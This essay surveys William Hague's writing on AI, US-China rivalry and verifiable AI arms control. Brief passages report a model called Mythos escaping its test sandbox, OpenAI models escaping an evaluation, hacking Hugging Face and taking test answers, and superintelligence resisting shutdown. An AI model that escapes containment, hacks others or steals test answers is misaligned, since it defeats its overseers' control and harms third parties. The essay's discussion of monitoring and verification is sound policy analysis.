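# William Hague on AI, geopolitics and competition with China

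## Hague's record in diplomacy and his writings on AI

William Hague is a British Conservative politician who was Foreign Secretary from May 2010 to July 2014 and now writes and speaks regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) and foreign policy. He holds that AI is becoming a foundation of power between states and that the United States and China are racing for it. In much of his recent work, he considers what countries of Britain's size can do about that race and about the dangers of the technology. As Foreign Secretary, he tried to get governments to agree on rules for the internet, and he now takes some of the same positions on AI that Britain took on cyberspace while he was in office.

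Hague entered the House of Commons in 1989 and led the Conservative Party in opposition from 1997 to 2001, facing Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister with whom he later wrote about AI. He became the party's foreign affairs spokesman in December 2005 and foreign secretary when David Cameron formed a coalition government in 2010. He left the Commons in 2015 and joined the House of Lords later that year. By January 2018 he was chairman of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London. Lofthouse (2025), in *Hague Speaks on Global Security*, writes that Hague is a columnist for The Times and, since April 2024, chair of the international advisory board of Hakluyt, a firm that advises companies. He has been Chancellor of the University of Oxford, its ceremonial head, since February 2025.

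### Rules for cyberspace, 2010 to 2014

Seven weeks after becoming Foreign Secretary, Hague gave the first of four linked speeches on foreign policy. In *Britain's Foreign Policy in a Networked World* (2010) he listed the changes he thought Britain had to adapt to: economic power was moving east and south, more countries had a say in international decisions, security threats had grown more complex, and British forces were fighting insurgents and pirates more often than they fought other states. The most striking change, in his view, was the arrival of a "networked world", in which influence lay increasingly with loose and shifting networks of states. The internet had also given individuals, businesses and campaign groups a role in relations between countries, which foreign ministers had once kept to themselves. He wanted Britain to respond by building ties with many more countries, including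 China, and complained that it still exported more to Ireland than to India, China and Russia combined. Western governments then expected China and Russia to settle into the existing order. "We believed that the rest of the world would become more like us," Hague recalled in the 2025 lecture that Lofthouse reported.

In his speech *Security and freedom in the cyber age*, given at the Munich Security Conference on 4 February 2011, Hague described attacks on his own department. The month before, a hostile state's intelligence agency had sent three of his staff an email that seemed to come from a colleague and carried malicious code. The government had already put £650 million into cyber security at home. Hague also wanted international norms, which are shared but not legally binding expectations of how states should behave, and he offered to host a conference on them.

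He proposed seven principles as a start: governments should act proportionately and within the law; everyone should be able to get online; users should respect differences of language, culture and ideas; cyberspace should stay open to innovation and the free flow of information; privacy and intellectual property deserve protection; states should fight online crime together; and competition should give investors a fair return. Only the first directly concerns what one state may do to another, and Hague did not define "proportionate".

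On 12 September 2011, before the conference met in London on 1 and 2 November, the UN ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the Secretary-General their own plan as a draft resolution. *International code of conduct for information security* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) asked states to pledge not to use information technology for hostile acts or aggression, and to help curb information that incites "terrorism, secessionism or extremism" or undermines the stability of other countries. Freedom online would be subject to each country's laws, and the preamble made internet policy a sovereign right of states.

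Both the code and Hague's principles were voluntary, so the dispute over the code was more about its content than its legal form. Russia also wanted a treaty, and presented a separate draft convention in Yekaterinburg that same month. Its communications minister, Igor Schegolev, called for "legally binding international agreements" on the subject, according to the Presidential Library's *Information technologies and security*.

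More than 700 people from some 60 countries, including ministers, company executives and campaigners, attended the London Conference on Cyberspace. In *Foreign Secretary opens the London Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague asked for "understood rules of the road" and warned against "the heavy hand of State control". Two days of talks produced an agenda for further work and two follow-up conferences, in Hungary and South Korea. In *Foreign Secretary's closing remarks at the London Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague reported "no appetite at this stage" for new binding instruments. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit organisation, likewise found widespread agreement that states would not negotiate a treaty soon.

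In his October 2012 *Foreign Secretary speech at the Budapest Conference on Cyberspace*, Hague dismissed a treaty as "cumbersome to agree, hard to enforce and too narrow in its focus". The British government gave fuller reasons on 16 May 2013, in a reply that the United Nations (2013) published alongside those of other states. It argued that victims often cannot tell reliably who attacked them, that many attackers are not states, and that the technology changes at "net speed" while the trust needed for a binding agreement could take decades to build. It said that treaties of this kind work only as the culmination of diplomacy, not as its starting point. Much of this argument concerns verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Hague later objected to AI treaties without inspection on the same grounds.

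Britain opposed covering all of cyberspace in one instrument, particularly one that included Russian and Chinese ideas about content, but it promoted the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a binding treaty with a limited subject. In its 2013 reply, the government rejected treaties and comprehensive codes of conduct on the ground that the subject was too immature for either. It also rejected the term "information security" where governments used it to treat information itself as a threat, since that could justify censorship.

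In *London Conference on Cyberspace concludes*, Hague told reporters that the meeting had created "an unstoppable process" towards agreement on norms. But David Fidler, a law scholar at Indiana University, argued in *London Conference reveals 'fault lines' in global cyberspace and cybersecurity governance* (2011) that the gap between the interest in the event and its results showed that global governance of cyberspace was in trouble. Britain's own record was also open to criticism. Earlier that year, Cameron had suggested powers to block social media. China praised him for it, and he then backed away from the idea. As DW's *Cyber summit* (2011) reported, John Kampfner of the campaign group Index on Censorship told the conference that Western governments found free expression "expendable" once their own stability was in question.

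Russia kept pursuing treaties. It put a draft convention on cybercrime before the UN in 2017 and won a vote in 2019 to open negotiations, which ended in a treaty. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, attributed that success partly to Russian persistence and partly to a "perceived lack of a legitimate alternative from the West". Britain and its allies had prevented negotiations on a general cyberspace treaty in 2011. They already had a cybercrime convention they liked, but declining to negotiate a new one only delayed it.

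### The evidence to the House of Lords, 2018

In 2011 Hague told governments that those resisting the free exchange of ideas online were "bound to fail". He was more cautious on 31 January 2018, when he appeared before the Lords Select Committee on International Relations for *UK Foreign Policy in Changed World Conditions* (2018). He still thought that digital technology had sped up international affairs. Days after the 2011 revolution in Tunisia, he had met young people there, mostly women, who had organised it from their computers without leaving home. Lord Hannay, a member of the committee, pointed to Egypt, where the same kind of uprising had ended in military rule. Hague agreed, and said that states had learned to shut social media down or use it themselves, and that the technology was "not a permanent advantage for either side". He added that China's control of its own platforms might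 even strengthen its sovereignty.

Hague thought international institutions were losing authority because power had become "much more diffuse", and that nobody could fix this quickly. He had taken office wanting to enlarge the UN Security Council and had realised within weeks that it was impossible. His remedy, as in 2010, was for Britain to belong to as many networks of states as it could and keep embassies in more places than its neighbours did.

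When the committee asked about the American alliance, Hague said that even "a small but clear lead" in AI and quantum computing would bring "an overwhelming advantage in military affairs, cyberspace and so on", and that no Western country could get such a lead without working closely with the United States. Asked about China, he said that by the 2040s a lead in AI could matter as much as being ahead on the atomic bomb had in the 1940s. He had in mind Xi Jinping's speech to the Communist Party congress the previous October, in which he thought Xi had declared an ambition to lead the field and use it to serve a very different kind of society.

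Hague made the comparison nearly five years before ChatGPT's release, so the recent excitement about AI cannot have prompted it. It was a forecast, however, and he did not tell the committee how a small lead would become an overwhelming one. In the same answer he criticised Donald Trump for competing with China in areas of natural partnership while doing too little to win the contests that mattered, so he was not arguing for hostility towards China in every area.

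### The texts on AI, 2023 to 2026

Hague's later writing on AI varies a good deal in how much of it is his own. His series with Blair began in February 2023 with a joint paper on science and technology. The volume on AI, Blair and Hague's *A New National Purpose* (2023), followed on 13 June. Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, published it and named seven contributors. Both men signed the foreword, so it is a safer guide to Hague's own views than the rest of the report, to which he lent his name. In the foreword they asked for ten times the planned increase in Britain's compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. They also wanted a national laboratory for AI safety, and a British push, with the United States and other allies, for a UN framework on urgent safeguards. According to the body of the report, Britain was so far behind that, on existing plans, the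 state would have only about as much compute in 2026 as OpenAI had needed in 2022 to train GPT-4, then a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models).

In March 2024 Hague wrote the foreword to *AI power and British strategy* (Bassett Cross, Halem and Elefteriu, 2024), a policy paper published by the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. He wrote that Britain "must make leading on AI a national priority" and endorsed its proposal for a "National AI Enterprise" that would align regulation, investment and international cooperation.

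On 12 January 2025, The Times published a commentary by Hague and Blair on the AI Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had drawn up for the prime minister, Keir Starmer. In *The New AI Action Plan*, Blair and Hague (2025) welcomed the plan's twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research but warned that Whitehall might carry it out badly. They counted the 2023 AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute, as progress. They wrote that the challenge is "so urgent", the risk of falling behind "so great" and the opportunities "so exciting" that only a relentless effort will do. Hague had used almost the same sentence in his foreword ten months earlier, a small clue that the joint text drew on his drafting, though it cannot settle who wrote what.

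The lecture that Lofthouse covered opened a seminar series on global security at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on 28 April 2025. AI was one of many themes, and Hague called it "the greatest ever challenge for the modern state". He also named ten trends that governments should plan for, including the decoupling of China and the United States, the decline of global governance, and the need for states to sponsor technology they had once left to the market.

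### The speech of April 2026

Hague's fullest statement of his position on international cooperation is *The Future of Multilateralism* (Hague, 2026), a speech he gave on 30 April 2026 at the Oxford Centre for Islamic Studies. He divided the history of the world since 1945 into three chapters, as he had in an earlier lecture, and then set out a four-part plan for middle powers. These are states with real influence that are not superpowers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan or Saudi Arabia. He argued that they must keep cooperation alive because the United States, Russia and China are all trying to revise the international order.

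Middle powers should begin by reforming the institutions they already have, from the World Trade Organization to the Security Council. In 2018 Hague said that any foreign minister would soon learn to forget Security Council reform for 10 or 20 years. He now backs a proposal by Germany, Japan, India and Brazil to add members to the council, because he thinks pressing for unlikely reforms still keeps the idea of cooperation going.

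Hague next considers new threats, above all AI but also space debris and engineered organisms. Where feasible, he wants multilateral agreements on these threats, open to all or most states and usually made through a body such as the UN. Where such agreements are not feasible, he would settle for norms, and he puts AI in this category.

He then turns to plurilateral agreements, which a smaller group of states chooses to join. One of his examples concerns companies that make DNA to order. About two-thirds of them are in nine countries, so a screening agreement among those nine could cover most of the trade and set an example for other countries.

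The last part of the plan is for middle powers to build up their own strength through "big sticks, strong stacks, and deep stocks". The sticks are military, and he cites Britain's failure to act in Syria as a warning. A tech stack is the set of layers a technology depends on, which for AI are minerals, chips, data centres, data and models. Hague thinks it is a fantasy that any middle power could own the whole stack. He argues that it should spread its dependence over several partners and try to hold a chokepoint, a layer that one country or firm controls and others cannot easily replace, as the Dutch company ASML does with its machines for making advanced chips. He also suggests that several countries jointly back a developer such as Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada. He calls such companies "open source", though "open-weight" is the more exact term for models whose trained parameters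 anyone can download and run. The stocks are reserves of energy, food and medicines. He noted that even a superpower can suffer without them, as when Iran pushed Washington into talks by putting oil traffic through the Strait of Hormuz at risk.

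## Why he sees AI as a contest between the United States and China

Hague argues that much of a state's economic and military strength now comes from technology. In his April 2026 speech, he described a "desperate race" between the United States and China for advantage in AI, biotechnology and other new fields. He thinks this rivalry is harder to manage than the Cold War was, because the two powers have established so little cooperation.

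In most of his examples of how technology becomes power, a country gains leverage by controlling supplies that others need. China's hold over critical minerals helped it force Donald Trump to negotiate over tariffs in 2025, and Taiwan's advanced chips give the United States a reason to protect the island. He made a stronger claim to the Lords in 2018, that even a small lead in AI and quantum computing would bring an overwhelming military advantage.

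In a 2024 paper with a foreword by Hague, Bassett Cross and colleagues explain how a lead might grow. They argue that a country with outdated methods of production could once compensate with more capital and labour. Now, they say, innovation is so fast that a country which falls behind suffers a long decline in output and also loses military strength. Hague did not make this argument in his foreword.

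### A history in three chapters

Hague explains the lack of cooperation by imagining a history of the world since 1945, written decades from now. Its first chapter, on the Cold War, is "danger, with equilibrium". The second, "excitement, with new equilibrium", runs from the fall of the Iron Curtain to the mid-2010s. The current chapter is "danger and excitement, but with no equilibrium", in which rivalry between great powers has returned while AI and biotechnology advance quickly.

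Lofthouse reported that in Hague's Oxford lecture a year earlier, the themes of the three chapters were danger, excitement, and the two combined. Hague also warned against thinking of either earlier period as calm, and mentioned the Cuban missile crisis, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crash. "We were lucky; there was no poly-crisis," he said, meaning that the crises had not all happened at the same time.

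Equilibrium is central to the 2026 version. Hague did not define the term, but he seems to mean that rivals compete within agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear and biological weapons while they were enemies, and he concludes that today's rivals could cooperate too.

This comparison gives the Cold War a little too much credit. Hague counts the United Nations among its achievements, but the wartime allies founded it in 1945, before the Cold War properly began. The two superpowers did not agree to limit nuclear tests until 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet bomb and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. By that standard, it is less surprising that Washington and Beijing had agreed so little about AI by April 2026.

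The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) agreed with Hague about the present. In a Hoover Institution working paper that June, he saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI between the two countries. He described two races, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies, restrained only by money and physical limits. Hague pays much less attention to the race among companies, although it produced some of his best evidence.

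The two governments took a first step on September 24, when Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House. They launched a dialogue on AI but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and unlike the later missile treaties, these steps give the two governments a way to talk in an emergency but do not limit what either can build.

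### From a Western lead to a revisionist America

Hague's view of the race has changed since 2018, when he compared a future lead in AI to being ahead on the atomic bomb in the 1940s. His June 2023 foreword with Blair was about Britain's chance to lead in safe AI, and it did not repeat the comparison or mention China.

In the foreword he wrote alone in March 2024, Hague argued that Britain's priority must be to ensure that "we and the West lead in this field", partly for economic reasons and partly so that autocracies such as China did not gain a significant advantage. He quoted Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". The United States and China were ahead, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were spending "colossal sums", and Mistral had become a leading French developer within a year. Hague thought Britain could not match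 such public spending and should compete by giving its companies better access to private capital, skilled staff, data and compute.

In 2024 Hague counted the United States as part of the West, whose lead he wanted to secure. By April 2025 he was criticising Trump's strategy and predicting that Russia would "take the USA for a ride" while staying close to China. A year later he called America, Russia and China "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to overturn the existing order, and said America had gone "from architect to arsonist". It had helped design the post-war institutions, but under Trump it had left the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization, UNESCO and more than 60 other international bodies. By Hague's figures it also owed the United Nations more than $4 billion. He thought only China gained from this, because it was expanding its role in bodies such as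 the International Telecommunication Union, which sets communications standards.

Some of the change may be because Hague wrote the foreword for a paper on British strategy, while his speech was about the future of international cooperation. But Trump also returned to office between the two, and the withdrawals Hague listed came after his return.

He still favours the United States over China. He cited with approval Pax Silica, an American initiative to strengthen supply chains for AI and other technologies with allies. He also argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrain Western countries while Russia and China ignored it. His support for the American side fits awkwardly with his description of America as an arsonist. He can hold both views because leaving an agreement openly is different from secretly breaking it, but he can no longer assume that an American lead helps the order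 he wants to protect.

Hague has been more consistent about Britain. In January 2025, he and Blair were still urging all parties to secure "Britain's leadership in science and technology". He has also consistently argued that the countries that lead in AI will have more power, and that the technology needs safeguards.

### The Iran war and Mythos

Hague's main military example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. He said that AI had sped up military decisions and helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a figure he took from The Times. He worries that armed forces may hand more life-and-death decisions to machines as each tries to get through the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, faster than its rivals.

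The figure shows how fast the campaign moved, but not how much of that speed came from AI. It also reveals little about a conflict between the United States and China, because it comes from a war against a much weaker opponent. By Hague's own account, Iran still pushed Washington into talks, so any advantage AI gave the American military was not overwhelming in the sense he had predicted in 2018.

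His main example from cyber security is Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Citing Axios, Hague said that it had found bugs in "every major operating system and web browser" and had built a working demonstration of how to exploit them on the first attempt in 83% of cases. The 83% figure measures how often the model turned flaws into attacks, which is easier than breaking into a well-defended network. Hague added that the model had broken out of the isolated environment in which Anthropic was testing it, and that Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months.

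Several former Biden administration officials saw the AI model Mythos as a reason to race harder against China. The NonZero Newsletter reported that one of them, Chris McGuire, argued that the consequences of falling behind China in AI had become real. He wanted tighter restrictions on chip exports to maximise the American lead. Hague cited the same model as a reason for more international cooperation.

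Anthropic's forecast matters to both arguments. If competitors can match such a model within 18 months, the leading country has limited time to find and fix the flaws in its own systems, which is valuable but far short of lasting dominance.

Hague thinks the biggest danger from AI is "its misuse by humans with bad intentions". He also takes loss of control seriously, and said that a superintelligent system might one day decide it would prefer a world without people and that governments showed little sign of preparing. He did not explain why he ranks misuse first. Several of his examples do involve a human attacker, such as cyber attacks and the design of deadlier viruses, but the escape of Mythos from its sandbox does not.

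The ranking of AI's dangers affects how much the race matters. If the main danger is people misusing AI, it is very important who has the best models, but a lead for the friendlier country offers much less protection if developers cannot control their own models.

An incident in July 2026 made the second possibility more concrete. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recounts that OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sealed environment during an internal evaluation, hacked Hugging Face, a separate AI company, and took the answers to the test OpenAI had set them. The paper points out that the models belonged to an American company and ran on American chips in an American data centre. A ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the incident, though the incident does not settle which danger is greater.

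### How close the two countries are

The United States is far ahead in computing hardware. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI researchers Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

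That comparison covers only two sites, but the gap in chips is also wide. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as the American company Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because American export controls limit how it can expand.

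The gap in models is much narrower. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which Chatham House judged able to compete with the latest models from leading American laboratories. It topped a popular coding benchmark and was cheaper to use, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. Moonshot also promised to release it as an open-weight model.

American companies were already building on Chinese models, which is odd in a race between the two countries. Chatham House cited an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among start-ups that use open models, about 80% rely on Chinese ones.

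These facts weaken the comparison with the atomic bomb. The United States kept its bomb designs secret and still lost its monopoly after four years, whereas Chinese developers are giving their models away. That would make it hard for any country to keep a small lead in models for long, though the lead in chips may last. China's open models also give it less leverage than its minerals do. Beijing can stop mineral exports, but it cannot take back a model a company has already downloaded, even if it could stop the release of later versions.

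### Whether it is a race

Some critics think the idea of a race has spread because it is useful to technology companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its use in lobbying from 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign against a Californian bill on safety testing. The campaign warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

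An argument can serve a company's interests and still be true, so Transformer's evidence about China matters more. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, raising growth and coping with demographic change. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies, rather than to a weapon that one country gets first.

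This evidence has limits. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and in 2017 the government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that China's present strategy suits a country that is short of advanced chips. China might choose a different strategy if it had more of them.

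The evidence against what Hague said in 2018 is stronger than the evidence against his 2026 speech. A contest to build AGI first would resemble the race to build the atomic bomb. But he now speaks of several technologies and of influence gained through supply chains, and a country can gain that kind of influence by spreading AI through its economy. The American and Chinese governments also compete openly. In the first line of its 2025 action plan, the Trump administration declares that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI.

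Other critics object to the assumption that only one country can win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge collection of essays, Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that one side's gain in AI is always the other's loss. Hague's view is less absolute, since he thinks both countries would benefit from rules on space debris and could cooperate on some other risks.

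Skidelsky (2025), in *Robots as Weapons of War*, considers what happens to AI when people see international relations as inherently warlike and AI mainly as a weapon. There is some evidence that talk of a race does harm. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Hague wants such guardrails, and unlike the companies that Transformer describes, he does not use the race as a reason to avoid regulation at home. But he does use it to argue against binding limits on military AI, and a Chinese official who believed America was racing for dominance could make the same argument.

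## Who should set the rules, and whether they can be enforced

Hague chooses between multilateral agreements, norms and plurilateral agreements partly based on whether inspectors could check that states are complying. He chooses norms for AI mainly because he thinks nobody could verify a treaty on it.

The rules Hague favours also depend a good deal on whether armed forces want the technology. In his April 2026 speech, he was hopeful about rules that would benefit every major power. NASA and China already warn each other when spacecraft might collide. Experts at a 2025 conference agreed that researchers should not try to create "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose reversed molecules could hide them from immune systems. But for technologies with military uses, Hague would consider only agreements with "tough and clear" inspection.

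As an example of a norm, he mentioned the broad principles on military AI that a group of countries had recently agreed on. According to the Reuters report he cited, the United States and China opted out. Such norms may guide the countries that accept them, but they do not restrain the two whose race worries him most.

### The argument against a treaty

Hague does not set out his case against a binding treaty on military AI formally, but it comes to this:

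1. An arms control agreement that nobody can verify is worse than none, because honest states keep it while their adversaries ignore it.
2. Inspectors verify agreements by counting or measuring something, such as nuclear warheads or the level to which a country has enriched its uranium.
3. AI offers nothing comparable to measure, so there would be "no way of knowing" whether a government was running a forbidden programme.
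4. Countries such as Russia and China would ignore a ban.

A binding ban would therefore restrain only the countries that keep their word. Hague applies this argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He calls proposals to prohibit them well-intended but "misplaced".

His main precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of enforcement. He says there is credible evidence that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have all broken it, citing a US State Department compliance report. Yet earlier in the speech he named treaties on biological weapons as proof that enemies can cooperate. If the convention was an achievement even though some states cheated, his claim that an unverified treaty is "worthless" is not always true. Inspections don't guarantee compliance either, since Hague says Russia is also suspected of breaching the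 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors.

His other example is a treaty that Russia and China have proposed against placing weapons in outer space. It contains no verification methods, and Hague believes the two countries designed it to hamper Western defences. That is a reason to suspect their motives, but the treaty never came into force, so it isn't evidence of how states behave under a treaty.

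Hague also tends to conflate verification with enforcement, which means punishing a state for breaking an agreement. In his own account of Syria, Britain knew that Bashar al-Assad had used chemical weapons, and its problem was finding the will to respond. Better inspection of AI would not solve that problem, since no coalition of middle powers could force the United States or China to shut down a data centre.

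### The UN framework of 2023

Three years earlier, in their June 2023 foreword, Blair and Hague had made a more ambitious proposal for a UN framework on urgent safeguards. LBC's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI* (2023) opened with the proposal.

The body of the report, which staff wrote, went much further. It proposed "a new UN framework or treaty" limited to the most urgent dangers, with negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons and on the use of AI in laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It also listed capabilities that governments should consider banning outright, including AI that copies itself and AI that helps to create biological weapons. Britain's proposed national laboratory would become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

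The foreword is compatible with what Hague said in 2026, because a UN framework need not be binding. The chapters are harder to reconcile with it, because they propose to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons and "begin identifying how such bans could be enforced", whereas Hague now thinks enforcement virtually impossible. Since he did not write those chapters, they are weak evidence that he changed his mind. His doubts about treaties that nobody can check go back at least to the cyberspace conference of 2011, so the 2023 report looks like the exception.

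The report recommended that Britain and the United States seek an agreement among all nuclear powers to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. The American and British governments had already made similar commitments. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle, though without any means of checking that either country kept to it.

Inspectors could hardly verify such a promise, because they would need to see inside each country's command system. It is still worth having, because a government gains little by secretly letting a machine launch its missiles and so is less tempted to cheat than with most weapons. This fits Hague's preference for norms, but it also shows that his first premise is too broad, since the harm an unverified agreement does depends on how much a country would gain by cheating.

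### What inspectors could measure

The third premise is the weakest. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. According to the 2023 report, OpenAI used about 30,000 to train a single model. Inspectors can count chips, as they count warheads, without needing the model's design. Nuclear inspectors do not need a country's bomb designs either, because they can track the uranium and plutonium a bomb requires.

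*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this might work. Both sides would watch the entrances where chips enter and leave a data centre, using fences and cameras that most sites already have. Foreign inspectors could also install their own cameras inside to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. The paper rates monitoring of the entrances as highly feasible in under two years and cites a precedent in START, part of the series of nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow that Hague holds up as a model.

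Counting chips does not reveal how they are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes ways to tell forbidden training from permitted inference (running an existing model). Large-scale training spreads one calculation over many chips that must constantly exchange results, while a finished model can run on far fewer. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would therefore hinder training more than inference. Monitors outside a data center could look for further clues in its power use, heat and network traffic. The IAEA already supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

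These methods work best at sites that inspectors know about. Epoch AI's satellite study of Horinger suggests that large sites are hard to hide, but a government could spread its chips over many small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that one of its checks becomes difficult when a data centre mixes old chips with new, or AI chips with other kinds. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same hardware, so a limit on training would have to tighten over time. Both papers propose a system that no pair of rival governments has tried.

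Hague's account of the tech stack suggests a way to close part of the first gap. If a few suppliers such as ASML and Taiwan's chipmakers control the hardware, governments could record chips as they leave the factory and ask where they went. Hague treats these chokepoints as a source of national power and does not consider using them to verify an agreement.

Hague's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons. A drone can carry its own small computer, and its software determines whether it waits for a human order or attacks without one. An inspector who counted every drone and data centre would learn little about how the drones were programmed, and an army could change the software after the inspector left. "Virtually impossible" is therefore a fair description of verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, but it is too strong for a limit on very large training runs, to which Hague applies the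 same argument.

### Agreements among the few

Hague's plurilateral approach, an agreement among a few countries, relies on those countries holding most of a capability. An agreement among nine countries would reach 660 (64.5%) of the 1,023 companies that make DNA to order: 255 in the United States, 135 in China, 59 in India, 49 in Britain, and the others in Germany, Turkey, Spain, France and Italy. He has in mind measures such as compulsory screening for benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

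That leaves 363 companies outside, and a terrorist needs only one supplier that does not check its customers. The figures also count companies, which may differ greatly in how much DNA they sell. Hague answers that the nine would set a standard for other countries as the industry spreads, which is plausible but would take time.

Space debris suits his method better. The world launched 4,510 objects into space in 2025, compared with 222 in 2015. The United States accounted for 82% of them and China for 8%, so a deal between the two would cover 90% of new objects. The risk of collision grows with the number of objects, so such a deal could do a lot of good even if every other country stayed out, though it would not remove the debris already in orbit.

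The same reasoning seems to favour an AI agreement between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models. This is an inference from Hague's examples, not one he draws himself. If the main worry is losing control of the most capable models, a deal between the two countries would cover most of the risk, as with debris, because only a few developers can build such models. Misuse is more like DNA synthesis, because a single open-weight model from a third country could be enough to enable it. Hague thinks misuse is the bigger danger, so the case for a two-country deal is weaker on his view. He would also insist on inspection, because AI has military uses.

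Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for such a deal. He wants the two countries to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s. He also wants the leading companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

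His main reason is that an American lead could cause a war. China might fear a crippling cyber attack and try to take control of Taiwan, and with it the world's most advanced chip factories, before its position got worse. Hague says much less about the harm of having no treaty than about the harm a bad treaty could do to the West.

They also disagree about when a weaker power will negotiate. Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States, but he thinks China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. Hague says Beijing refuses nuclear talks until its arsenal is roughly as large as America's. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi launched in September 2026 gives Ferguson some support, though China has so far agreed only to talk. Ferguson does not propose an inspection scheme, which Hague would surely ask for.

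### Prohibiting superintelligence

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for going beyond arms control in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for RUSI, which Hague once chaired. He defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than people in every domain and able to escape their control. He writes that superintelligent AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off.

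Browne compares the current situation with 1945, when scientists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated the risk, found it extremely small and went ahead. He argues that leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance today. He wants Britain to prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He adds that the AI Security Institute cannot do this job because it tests companies' models only with their consent.

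Hague's writing suggests he would reply that a British ban would bind Britain while American and Chinese companies carried on, and that nobody could be sure other signatories were complying. He would probably add that Britain would lose influence, because he believes the states that lead in a technology have the most say over its rules. Google DeepMind is based in London, and a ban might simply move its most advanced work abroad.

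Browne answers the point about cheating by arguing that no state benefits from a machine nobody can control, so a government that broke the ban would endanger itself. The 2023 report, written by staff, made a similar assumption about China when it said that the Communist Party wanted AI it could control. But the danger would deter a government only if it believed its own project was at risk. If Washington or Beijing thought it could control a superintelligent system, it would have a strong reason to build one first, and Hague's objection would still apply. Browne and Hague therefore differ partly over what governments believe, which neither examines closely.

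### Democracies and middle powers

In his 2024 foreword, Hague wanted the West to lead in AI and wanted autocracies such as China to be denied an advantage. The 2023 report, written by staff, refers to "safe, democratically controlled AI". In the 2026 speech, his coalitions consist of middle powers and "likeminded countries", including "Western nations, Islamic countries, and states from the rest of the world". These countries are meant to share a belief in international rules, whatever their form of government.

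He even holds up two Gulf monarchies as examples. Abu Dhabi has released its own open model, K2 Think, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain is building data centres with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Hague was speaking at the Oxford Centre for Islamic Studies, which may explain some of the emphasis. But the change also follows from his method. A rule on space debris has to include the countries that launch rockets, and a rule on DNA has to include the countries that make it. His nine include China and Turkey.

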